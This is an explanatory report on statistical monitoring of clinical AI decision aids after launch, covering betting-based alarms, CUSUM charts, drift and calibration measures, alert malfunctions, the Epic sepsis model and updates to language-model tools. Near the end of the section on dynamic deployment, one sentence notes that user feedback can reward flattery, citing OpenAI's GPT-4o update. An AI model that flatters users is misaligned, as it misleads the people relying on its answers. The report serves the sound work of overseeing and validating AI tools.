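Suppose a tool's error rate is meant to be 5% and the hospital fears that it has risen to 10%. An analyst starts with €1 of play money and bets against the 5% claim, case by case. Under the feared rate, an error is twice as likely as under the claimed one (0.10 ÷ 0.05), and a correct case is about 0.947 times as likely (0.90 ÷ 0.95). The analyst therefore multiplies the money by 2 after each error and by 0.947 after each correct case. If the true rate is 5%, the average factor is

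0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 0.10 + 0.90 = 1

so the bet is fair, and the analyst cannot expect to make money. Statisticians call the amount at any moment an *e-value*, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the claim is true. A large e-value is evidence against the claim.

The analyst raises the alarm at €20. To see why, suppose that the analyst stops betting on reaching €20 and keeps the money. Every bet until then is fair, and afterwards the amount doesn't change, so the average after any number of cases is still €1. Let *p* be the probability of having reached €20 by then. The runs that got there hold at least €20 each, and the others hold at least nothing, so

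1 ≥ 20 × *p*

which means that *p* is at most 5%. The number of cases does not appear in the argument, so the limit holds however long the analyst continues. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. In general, as *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) puts it, the money ever reaches 1/α with a probability of at most α.

Five errors in the first ten cases would raise the alarm (2⁵ × 0.947⁵ ≈ 24). If the true rate is 10%, the natural logarithm of the money grows on average by

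0.10 × ln 2 + 0.90 × ln 0.947 ≈ 0.0207

per case. The logarithm of 20 is 3.00, so the alarm takes roughly 3.00 ÷ 0.0207 = 145 cases. The real average is slightly higher, because the last doubling usually carries the money past €20. Single runs vary a lot, and about one in 20 takes more than 400 cases.

The bet is the best one if the feared error rate is right, but it works poorly for smaller changes. If the true rate is below about 7.2%, the money tends to shrink, and the alarm may never come. The analyst can hedge by staking 50 cents on a rate of 10% and 50 cents on 7%. If the rate is 10%, hedging delays the alarm by at most about 34 cases, because the first stake has to grow to €20 from 50 cents instead of €1.

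If the monitoring has a fixed end, the threshold of 20 is stricter than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to calculate a lower threshold, but the guarantee may then fail if monitoring continues past that end.

### Always-valid results, and what they cost

An analyst who prefers a P value can divide 1 by the largest amount the bet has reached so far. A peak of €8 gives 0.125. The analyst can check this always-valid P value at any time without raising the risk of a false alarm. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) built one for A/B tests by spreading the stake over many possible effect sizes, and a commercial testing platform adopted it in January 2015.

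A *confidence sequence* is a version of a confidence interval for results that are checked repeatedly. The analyst bets against every possible value of the effect at once and keeps the values against which no bet has reached €20. With 95% probability, the resulting range contains the true effect at every look, from the first to the last. Adobe's testing service uses confidence sequences, and Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues tried them on thousands of real experiments (*Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, 2023).

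Allowing for daily checks makes the range wider. With one common formula, a confidence sequence is at least about 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary interval. If the antibiotic test found a drop of 5 points after including all its patients, the ordinary interval would run from about 1.5 to 8.5 points, and the confidence sequence from about −0.4 to 10.4.

Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* compares group-sequential and always-valid tests in simulations with 500 users per group. The group-sequential tests detected a real effect about 90% of the time, while the always-valid tests detected it 72% to 76% of the time. But when more users arrived than planned, the group-sequential tests' false positive rate rose from 5% to 7% or 8%.

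A group-sequential design is therefore usually the better choice for an A/B test with a known end. An always-valid test suits experiments of unpredictable length and guardrail metrics that staff want to check at any hour.

### Watching without an end

Monitoring an AI tool after launch has no final analysis, because checks continue as long as the tool is in use. Such monitoring is still rare in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for post-launch monitoring.

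The simple bet is a poor monitor over long periods. If the tool works well for 1,000 cases, the analyst's euro shrinks to about €0.00000006. If the error rate then doubles, the bet must first win back those losses, so the alarm takes about 950 cases instead of 145. In general, a monitor that limits the risk of ever raising a false alarm to 5% must react more slowly as time goes on.

The CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum), which industry has used since the 1950s, solves this by topping the money up to €1 whenever it falls below that:

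new amount = factor × max(old amount, 1)

The factor is still 2 after an error and 0.947 after a correct case. The top-ups void the 5% guarantee, so a false alarm will eventually occur. Statisticians judge such a chart by its *average run length*, the average time until a false alarm, and by how quickly it detects a real change.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, prove a limit on false alarms. Suppose a new gambler with €1 joins at every case, and all of them keep betting against the 5% claim. After *n* cases they have brought in €*n*. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, so on average they hold €*n* in total. If the alarm sounds when they hold €10,000, they must have brought in at least €10,000 on average by then, so a false alarm takes at least 10,000 cases on average. The CUSUM amount is the richest gambler's money, which can't exceed the total, so the same limit applies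 to it.

For a tool with 100 cases a day, the limit gives:

| Alarm threshold | False alarms per year, at most | Average cases to detect a rise from 5% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 365 | 220 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 330 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 450 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 560 |

Real false alarms are rarer than these limits, so a team can find a lower threshold by simulation.

The older Shewhart control chart plots each day's result and raises an alarm if it falls outside the normal range, usually within three standard deviations of the average. For this tool, the limit would be 12 errors in a day. The chart catches a sudden breakdown well, but it treats each day separately, so a lasting rise from 5 to 8 errors a day would cross the limit on only about one day in ten. A CUSUM chart adds up the small excesses over successive days. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* (Sibanda and Sibanda,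 2007) describes one designed to detect a 50% rise in the odds that a newborn is in poor condition five minutes after birth, using four years of records as the baseline.

### What a late warning costs

A team can also use the table to choose its threshold. Each tenfold cut in false alarms delays a real alarm by only about 110 cases. With an error rate of 10% instead of 5%, those 110 cases contain five or six additional errors. Moving from 1,000 to 10,000 could save up to 33 needless investigations a year, but it would allow those five or six extra errors each time the tool really gets worse. A bank whose software sorts invoices would accept this trade. A hospital whose tool screens for sepsis might prefer the investigations, as long as staff still take them seriously.

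Spotify notes that if a team adds up the harm from false alarms, missed effects and waiting, the best rule is often a threshold on the same kind of ratio that the betting test uses. The team can therefore start from either these harms or error rates and get similar alarms.

### Cases that resemble each other, and seasons

The guarantees depend on assumptions that real data often break. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, attached a betting monitor to models that forecast series such as electricity use, traffic and weather. On artificial data that met the assumptions, it raised a false alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On the real series it raised alarms in all 135 runs, where the theory allows about seven. Each alarm made the software adapt faster, and in one weather series this made the forecasts far worse than using no monitor. Some of these alarms may have been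 correct, since the real series may have changed. But the monitor also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data without any change when the software was correcting itself during the run.

A team can check how often its monitoring raises false alarms by replaying a past period in which the tool worked well and counting the alarms. It should also make the first response to an alarm easy and reversible, such as checking the data feed.

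Seasons are a predictable source of false alarms. Suppose the tool's error rate is always 8% in winter, because flu makes other illnesses harder to recognise. A monitor built for 5% would raise an alarm after about 520 winter cases, although nothing had gone wrong. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest predicting the expected value from known causes such as the season and monitoring only the difference between the observed and expected values. In the betting test, the analyst would change the factors in winter. With an expected rate of 8% and a feared rate of 16%, the money doubles after an error and is multiplied by 0.913 after a correct case. The hospital needs at least a year or two of records to know what a normal winter looks like. A/B tests and holdbacks don't need this correction.

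### Many metrics and groups at once

Eight independent metrics, each tested once at 5%, give a 34% chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, argues that the correction is less strict than its reputation suggests, because teams need to count only the metrics that could justify a launch. A guardrail can only block a launch, so adding guardrails does not make a false success more likely. With two success metrics and ten guardrails, the threshold is therefore 2.5% rather than 0.4%. Each metric can then have its own group-sequential test.

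In 1,296 experiments at Spotify, the correction reduced the share of comparisons that qualified for launch from 32.3% to 23.1%. But guardrails can block a good version by mistake, so the test needs more users. If the team also wants to stop a test early for harm, it has to correct for every metric that could trigger the stop.

Monitoring subgroups is harder because each one could raise a false alarm. A hospital that watches 20 patient groups with separate betting tests can keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% by raising the threshold from 20 to 400. This doubles the average delay, from 145 cases to 290. If a group makes up 5% of patients, the hospital must see 5,800 patients to collect 290 cases from it.

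The hospital can raise alarms sooner if it accepts that a small share of them will be false. The e-BH method ranks the groups by their e-values. With 50 groups and a limit of 10% on the average share of alarms that are false, it would flag the top five if each had an e-value of at least 100, whereas Bonferroni at 10% would require 500. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), the limit holds even if the groups' results depend on each other, as they do when one ward treats several groups.

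Monitors that compare the tool's inputs with past data can produce even more false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested five of them over 30 simulated days in which nothing changed. The population stability index, which divides an input's values into ten ranges and measures how much the share of cases in each has changed, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, but on fewer than two with 200. With 50 cases, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18 per input, just below the usual alarm level of 0.2. The monitor was watching 14 inputs, so at least one was likely to exceed that level. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised fewer than one false alarm in 30 days, however many cases there were each day.

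### Outcomes that arrive late

Suppose a tool handles 20 cases a day, and the hospital learns after 30 days whether each output was right. If the error rate doubles, the betting test still needs about 145 cases to detect it. The tool handles that many in about a week, but the hospital won't know the first result for a month. By the time the test raises an alarm, the tool will have been used on about 740 patients and made about 37 additional errors.

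Late outcomes can also cause false alarms. A wrong diagnosis may be discovered when the patient returns after three days, while a right one counts as right only after 30 days without a return. If the analyst enters results as they become known, the newest data will consist mostly of wrong diagnoses. The fixed follow-up window described earlier prevents this. Pocock recommended one for cancer trials and warned that patients who join while earlier patients are being followed up can change the result after the trial has stopped.

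Meanwhile, the hospital can monitor the information it has immediately. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a CUSUM chart of the findings of AI software for chest X-rays, adjusted for patients' age and sex, to detect when the software starts reporting a finding more or less often than usual. The chart gives an early warning but doesn't measure accuracy. The software could report pneumonia at the usual rate but in the wrong patients, or report it more often because more patients have it.

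### Shifting users towards the better version

With equal groups, half the patients get the worse version until the test ends. Under adaptive allocation, the software sends more of the new cases to whichever version has done better so far. Suppose the old version makes errors in 10% of cases and the new one in 5%. Over 2,000 cases, an equal split would produce 150 errors, while sending 90% of the cases to the new version would produce 110.

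The saving comes with a less precise estimate of the difference between the groups. With 1,800 cases in one group and 200 in the other, the confidence interval for the difference is about 1.7 times as wide as with 1,000 in each.

Adaptive allocation also distorts the averages. Suppose a version is right half the time, and the software gives it a second case only if it gets the first one right. In half of all runs it gets the first case wrong, and its recorded accuracy stays at 0%. In the other half, its accuracy after two cases averages 75%. Across all runs, its recorded accuracy averages 37.5% rather than 50%, because a version that starts with bad luck gets no chance to recover. Ordinary confidence intervals don't correct for this bias.

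If the shares change while the patients are also changing, the pooled totals can mislead, as they can in a staged release. The software should store the probability with which each case got its version, and never let it fall below, say, 10%. The analyst can then weight each case by one divided by that probability, so that a case that got the old version with a 10% chance counts ten times. This removes the bias but makes the result noisier. Betting tests can also handle changing shares, as long as the analyst fixes each bet before seeing the outcome.

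Adaptive allocation works best for small changes with quick results, such as the wording of an alert. With a 30-day outcome, the software would have assigned hundreds of patients before it had any results to use. It is also poorly suited to trials that randomise doctors, because moving doctors between versions causes contamination.

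## Why does a tool that passed its tests stop being valid?

An alarm shows that an AI decision aid's results have changed, but not why. The cause may be the data that reach the tool, the patients, medical practice, the model, or a setting that local staff edited. A hospital has to find the cause before it can fix the problem. Retraining the model will not fix a faulty data feed, and the new model may learn from the faulty data.

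### Broken and recoded inputs

At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, an alert reminded doctors to order a yearly thyroid test for patients who had been taking the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code in the records system changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the alert. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) reconstructed the effects in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*. Patients already on the drug kept the old code and still triggered the alert. New patients had the new code, but they would not have been due for an alert until they had taken the drug for a year. The number of alerts therefore looked normal for the first year, then fell slowly as the earlier patients stopped taking the drug, which made a sudden fault look like gradual drift.

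Nobody noticed the fault until February 2013, when the alert failed to appear while one of the researchers was demonstrating the system. Based on how often the alert appeared when it was working normally, the team estimated that it should have appeared 33,293 times during the fault. It appeared 23,519 times, 29% fewer than expected.

Another alert recommended blood-thinning drugs such as aspirin to heart patients who were not taking one. It relied on an outside service that sorted drugs into classes. After a restart, the service stopped classifying any drug as a blood thinner, so the alert also appeared for patients who were already taking one. In 19 days it appeared 94,343 times instead of about 24,751.

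Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns of faults, including code changes and software upgrades, across organisations and records systems. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, added nine cases that involved the way a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a list that included routes by which the drug doesn't reach the whole body, as with a skin cream.

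Machine learning makes such faults harder to see. A rule that looks for the wrong code produces no alerts, but a model usually returns a score whatever input it receives, as the Toronto kidney model did when it got PNG images instead of JPEGs.

### Edits by local staff

After the amiodarone discovery, Wright and colleagues plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and found that another, for blood lead tests in two-year-olds, had also stopped firing unnoticed. It had been off for 850 days, although nothing about the children's data had changed. Someone had added two conditions to the rule, one on sex and one on smoking status, perhaps while meaning to edit a different rule. Both conditions were blank, and the software treated a blank condition as never true. The team estimated that 176,708 alerts were missing, though one child can trigger several.

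During a software upgrade, programmers tidied up the code behind a system's reminders. Over the next few days, the system produced 1.24 million alerts instead of about 381,000. It recommended mammograms and Pap smears for a healthy two-month-old boy. Users reported the problem immediately.

The researchers also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Of these, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and nine had found them through ongoing testing. The sample was small and not representative. Because users complain about wrong alerts much more readily than about missing ones, the answers probably understate how often alerts fail to appear.

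A tool built on a language model uses a prompt in place of the rule. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that small changes to a prompt can change the output format so that the next program cannot read it. A warning that the model wrote correctly might then never reach the screen.

### New patients and new machines

A model may also be used on cases unlike those in its tests. Google tried its mammography AI in shadow mode at 12 London screening sites in 2023, with a threshold based on images from 2016. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks, the team raised the threshold, and the AI's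 rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Only the threshold was out of date, since the AI still separated cancers from healthy breasts as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both the old and the new data.

A change in equipment can alter a tool's results even if the patients stay the same. On past images from a Scottish screening programme, a commercial AI flagged 8% to 13% of women each month before the X-ray machines received a software upgrade, and 24% to 39% afterwards. The AI had not changed, and the upgrade made little difference to the human readers. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found that differences in software versions and image settings were common among 498 British machines, but it did not measure their effect on any AI.

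Some models perform nearly as well at a new hospital. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) describes a model that predicts delirium, a state of acute confusion, partly from clinical notes. Its AUC was 0.94 at the New York hospital where researchers developed it and, without retraining, 0.91 at a second hospital with older patients. Both hospitals belong to the same health system, so their staff may write notes in similar ways, and the result may not hold at hospitals elsewhere.

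### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known failure of a decision aid in use came mostly from how the tool was first evaluated, not from drift. Epic released its sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the gap arose because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and left out scores from after the clinician had acted.

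Epic's figures were therefore correct for what they measured, which was how well the model recognised sepsis that doctors had already recognised. The model even used antibiotic orders as an input. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study in which the model did no better than chance when it had only data from before patients were tested or treated. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external studies in which the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

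Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each health system can adjust to its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before the clinician first suspected sepsis.

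The sites still differed greatly. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. With thresholds set to catch that share, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. Michigan's figure was 13%, hardly better than the 12% found in 2021, although the alert would now catch 60% of cases instead of 33%. This comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently. The new version also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients met the sepsis criteria within that hour without one.

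Wong and colleagues collected their data right after each site switched versions, so the study cannot show how long the improvement lasts. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 still had the old one. A hospital that reads the 2021 or the 2026 results has to check which version it runs.

### Advice that no longer applies

A tool can also become invalid when the right answer changes. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists new clinical recommendations, workflows and hospital policies among the causes of faulty alerts.

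Suppose an alert recommends daily aspirin to healthy people over 60, and a new guideline advises against it. The alert still appears for the same patients, so its inputs and the number of alerts don't change. If experts keep grading the advice against the old guideline, it will score as well as before. The first sign of the problem may be a rise in overrides from doctors who have read the new guideline, which a manager could mistake for alert fatigue. The hospital therefore has to review the correct answers in its test set whenever a guideline changes.

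### Updates from the supplier

Some updates improve a tool without making it better at everything. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares an older and a newer version of a commercial mammography AI. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of cancers detected at screening, up from 87.1%. Among cancers found between screenings, the share with the highest score stayed at about 45%, which makes it less likely that the newer version just gives everyone higher scores.

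*Alteron* (2026) tests whether text classifiers, which sort text into categories, keep their decisions when the text changes but its meaning does not. After retraining, one model's accuracy rose from 46% to 73%, but the share of cases in which it kept its decision after the researchers inserted extra spaces fell from 69% to 45%. A decision aid with this weakness could change its advice because of how a clinician typed a note, and the problem would not show up in the accuracy figure.

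### Three measures of drift

Researchers distinguish a change in the inputs, often called covariate shift, from a change in the link between inputs and outcomes, called concept drift. The *population stability index* (PSI), one of the input monitors that Singh tested, measures the first. If *e* is the share of cases in a range at validation and *a* the share now, then

PSI = sum over all ranges of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* ÷ *e*)

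Consider a sepsis tool whose predicted risk depends only on age:

| Age | Share at validation | Share now | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 30% | 15% | 2% |
| 40 to 64 | 40% | 35% | 5% |
| 65 and over | 30% | 50% | 10% |

The three ranges contribute 0.104, 0.007 and 0.102, so the PSI is 0.21, just above the usual alarm level of 0.2. The tool may still be accurate, though. If the risk in each age group matches the tool's predictions, it will correctly predict 70.5 cases per 1,000 patients instead of 56.

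*Calibration* measures whether the predicted risks match what happens:

O/E = number of observed events ÷ sum of predicted risks

In the example, O/E stays at 1 despite the alarm. If instead the ages stay as they were at validation but a new infection doubles the risk for people aged 40 to 64, the PSI is 0 because the inputs have not changed. The tool still expects 56 cases per 1,000 patients, but 76 occur, so O/E rises to 1.36, and a team that monitored only the inputs would miss the increase.

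With 100 events, chance can move the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) by up to about 20% in either direction, so small departures from 1 mean little. A ratio of 1 can also hide errors that cancel out, such as predicted risks that are too high for the young and too low for the old. The analyst should therefore calculate O/E separately for each band of predicted risk. O/E doesn't apply to tools that give advice without a probability.

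*Discrimination* is the ability to rank patients, which the AUC measures:

AUC = pairs ranked correctly ÷ all pairs of one patient with the event and one without

A model can rank patients by risk well (good discrimination) but still predict too many or too few cases (poor calibration). *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* tested a model for primary care on 440 patients from a Dutch teaching hospital, of whom 163 had sepsis. The simpler form of the model had an AUC of 0.80, so it would rank a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it about 80% of the time, counting a tie as half. But its ratio of observed to expected cases (O/E) was 1.4, so it had predicted only about 116 cases.

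A decline can also take months to show up in the AUC. With 50 sepsis cases a month and a true AUC of 0.80, the monthly estimate will usually fall between about 0.73 and 0.87, so a drop to 0.75 could be mistaken for chance variation.

The measures work best together, because the combination suggests a repair:

| Inputs | O/E | AUC | Likely explanation | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Near 1 | Steady | A new mix of patients that the model handles well | Keep watching |
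| Steady | Far from 1 | Steady | The outcome has become more or less common | Rescale the risks or move the threshold |
| Changed overnight | Far from 1 | Lower | A broken or recoded input | Repair the data feed |
| Steady | Far from 1 | Lower | The link between inputs and outcome has changed | Retrain or withdraw the model |

Calculating O/E and the AUC requires outcomes, which arrive late and which the tool's advice may have altered. Alert counts are available immediately. Wright and colleagues' ratio of actual to expected alerts, also an O/E ratio, was about 0.71 for amiodarone and 3.8 for the blood-thinning drugs.

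### Tools built on language models

Many language-model tools run on a provider's computers, where the hospital cannot see what changes. *AI Assurance* (2026) reports that providers do not always publish a list of changes when they update hosted models, and that they retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. A newer model may follow the same prompt more strictly or interpret an ambiguous phrase differently. In a tool like AI Consult, whose prompt largely determines how often red warnings appear, a new model could shift the threshold for those warnings even if the prompt stays the same.

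Newer versions can also lose abilities. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's coding models keep doctests, short examples in a program's documentation that also serve as tests. Haiku 3 kept them all, Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all.

Silent changes are harder to prove. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, and the one it wrote for the same request the next day failed a test. The researchers took this as a sign of a change on the provider's side. But language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the functions a model writes pass 90% of the time, 9% of such pairs will be a pass followed by a failure even if nothing has changed. Running the same request 20 times on each day would have helped to distinguish a provider change from chance.

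The main safeguard is a fixed set of test cases that the team reruns after every update. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests including the tool's main tasks and its past failures. It compares versions by checking whether they introduce errors or leak private data, because their wording will probably differ and doesn't need to match.

Suppose a hospital has 300 such cases. It first runs the old version twice and finds that 12 answers change between right and wrong, which shows how much variation to expect from chance. After the update, 34 answers change, 24 from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. If the versions were equally good, the changes should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The new version is probably worse, by about five percentage points. Experts should still read all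 24 new errors, because a single dangerous one may matter more than the total.

Fixed test cases show only whether the tool has changed. Results on recent cases reflect changes in both the tool and the patients. The hospital can separate the two by running the old version on recent cases, but only until the provider retires that version. It should therefore choose a dated version that the provider promises not to alter, if there is one, and run the replacement beside it in shadow mode before the old one is retired. It should also keep some test cases from the staff who write the prompt, who may otherwise tune it to those cases.

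### Is the updated tool still the one that passed?

A validation test measures how a particular combination of model, prompt, threshold, data feed and screen performs when particular people use it. All of these can change while the product's name stays the same. If a new version does as well as the old one on a fixed set of cases and on recent ones, the earlier trial is still good evidence, though weaker than before. The problem is pressing for language models, because if a trial takes a year to run and another to publish, the model it tested may be out of use before the results appear.

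Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, propose treating updates as a normal part of using a tool. In the usual approach, which they call linear, developers train a model, freeze it and release it. In a dynamic deployment, the tool keeps changing in response to patients' results, expert reviews, user feedback and A/B tests, while the hospital continuously measures its performance. They argue that the system changes even when the model is frozen, because users and their habits change. In their view, a trial should test the whole system, including its users, its screens and the way it updates itself.

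For more than 30 years, early-stage drug trials have used statistical models that learn from incoming results which dose to give the next patients. The drug stays the same throughout, so the first patient's result still counts when the last one enrols. When an AI decision aid changes, however, its early results come from a version that no longer exists. If 20,000 patients are spread evenly over ten versions, each version has only 2,000, too few to compare rare outcomes.

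Rosenthal and colleagues also argue that a hospital need not isolate the cause of a decline if feedback can correct it. The Boston malfunctions weigh against this, because a model that retrained itself after the code change might have learned that hardly any new patients took amiodarone. The repair also required someone to find that change. User feedback can also favor flattery, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed.

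The strongest argument for dynamic deployment is that a hospital can validate the update procedure instead of each version. A trial could compare patients under a regularly updated tool with patients without one, and the result would apply to later versions as long as the procedure reliably stops bad ones. Stopping them depends on tests that the updates cannot influence, such as the fixed cases and a holdback. Rosenthal and colleagues themselves doubt that continual learning suits surgical robots or tools that act without a person, and they expect little benefit for image diagnosis. They also note that outcomes are hard to collect and that hospitals cannot retrain many of the leading models. Releasing frozen versions one at a time is safer for a sepsis alert, but a tool that drafts notes for a doctor to correct could reasonably change more often.

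### Version records, triggers and expiry

Reconstructing a tool's history requires more than the version number stored with each case. In Boston, staff were required to describe every rule change in a separate database, but it contained no entry for the lead alert after 2006. A software fault had also garbled the order of changes in the automatic log, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes. The system should therefore write the change log itself and save a full copy of every prompt, rule and threshold. Someone should check now and then that an old version can be restored from these records.

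The team should also decide in advance which events require a new test:

| Trigger | What to check |
|---|---|
| New model, prompt or document collection | Fixed test cases, run several times |
| Records software upgrade or new codes | Test patients in the live system, for all alerts |
| New scanner or laboratory equipment | Share of cases flagged, then the threshold |
| New site or patient group | Shadow mode, then O/E and AUC |
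| New guideline | The correct answers in the test set |
| Alert counts or O/E outside the agreed range | Data feed first, then the model |

The second row follows Wright and colleagues, who recommend retesting existing rules as well as new ones, and having someone other than a rule's author test it. For image software, a hospital may be able to borrow cases from schemes that already test human readers. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes a study that compared two versions of a commercial AI on such cases. These test sets contain unusually many cancers, so they give little information about how many healthy women a version would recall.

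Triggers work only if somebody notices the event, and nobody in Boston noticed the blank conditions. An approval with an end date does not depend on anyone noticing. The hospital approves one exact configuration for, say, a year, and renews it only after checking it again with the test patients, the fixed cases and the latest figures. A yearly renewal would have found the lead alert's fault within 365 days instead of 850 and saved about 100,000 alerts. Moscow's health system similarly put one mammography AI through a fifth calibration test before insurance began to cover readings with it in 2023.

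Reviews that start from complaints or acceptance rates are not enough on their own. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* reports that Vanderbilt University Medical Center holds monthly meetings on alerts with low acceptance. This is a good way to find annoying alerts, but it can miss alerts that fail to appear, because they have no acceptance rate.

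A tool's approval should expire into a safe default, because switching off a useful tool can also harm patients. The software could warn the team two months ahead and, if nobody renews the approval, go back to the last approved version or continue in shadow mode. Renewal must also take little enough work that staff don't simply sign without checking. Renewing 201 alerts every year means about four renewals a week, so a hospital might automate the checks that use test patients and have its experts spend their time on the tools that could do the most harm.

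## How is accuracy measured when the decision changes what can be observed?

To renew a tool's approval, a team compares the tool's recent advice with what happened afterwards. This comparison can mislead because decisions affect both what happens and what can be observed. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, no one learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Similarly, a doctor who treats a patient after a warning never learns whether the patient would have fallen ill without treatment.

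### Outcomes that nobody can see

The problem of selective labels is that an outcome can be observed only under the decision actually taken. Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 140 commit a new crime, and jails the other 300. A team checking a risk score can compare it only with the behaviour of the 700, whom the judge considered safe. If the judge jails everyone who has threatened a witness, the records contain no released defendant who did so, and a score that ignores threats will look as accurate as one that counts them.

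A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Collecting more cases does not help, because each new case also lacks the outcome of the option not chosen.

### Warnings that work

Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, all of whom would go into septic shock without extra treatment. Doctors treat them and prevent shock in 60. The records then contain 100 warnings and 40 cases of shock, so the tool's measured precision, the share of its warnings recorded as correct, is 40% instead of 100%. It would have been 10% if the doctors had prevented shock in 90 patients, and 100% if they had ignored every warning.

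In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025), Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues warn that clinicians may lose trust in a prognostic tool and stop using it because successful treatment makes its warnings look wrong. They suggest checking how consistently staff act on the advice, since apparently poor accuracy combined with high adherence may be a sign of success. But the records would look the same if many of the warnings had been false alarms and the treatment had no effect, so adherence alone cannot show whether the tool is accurate.

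The ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) fails in the same way. The tool predicted 100 cases and 40 occurred, so O/E is 0.4. If a team responded by rescaling the predicted risks, the tool would wrongly rate these patients as low-risk.

Good calibration after launch can even be a bad sign, for example when a hospital uses a model's predictions to decide whom to treat. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that if such a model is well calibrated both before and after launch, it has not improved anyone's treatment. Either the hospital treats the same patients as before, or it has changed treatment only for patients for whom treatment makes no difference.

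### Predictions that come true because people act on them

A pessimistic prediction can cause the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance. The patient does not get ECMO and dies, which appears to confirm the prediction. After several years in which no such patient gets ECMO, a retrained model predicts a 0% chance. If ECMO has improved in the meantime, the hospital will have no data from these patients to show it.

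A wrong prediction can also look correct in the records if acting on it brings about the predicted outcome. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that wrongly classes a patient as terminally ill. Doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient may die early as a result.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show how such harm can improve a tool's AUC. In their example, a hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, because of its side effects, and reserves it for those whom a model expects to live longest. These are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit most. With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, the result might be:

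| Alive after six months | Slow tumours | Fast tumours | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 70 | 40 | 0.65 |
| Only slow tumours get radiotherapy | 70 | 20 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model now separates survivors from the others better than before.

Whether a higher AUC is good news depends on what the hospital did before it had the model and whom it treats now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out each combination:

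| Before the model | With the model | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated nobody | Treats high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
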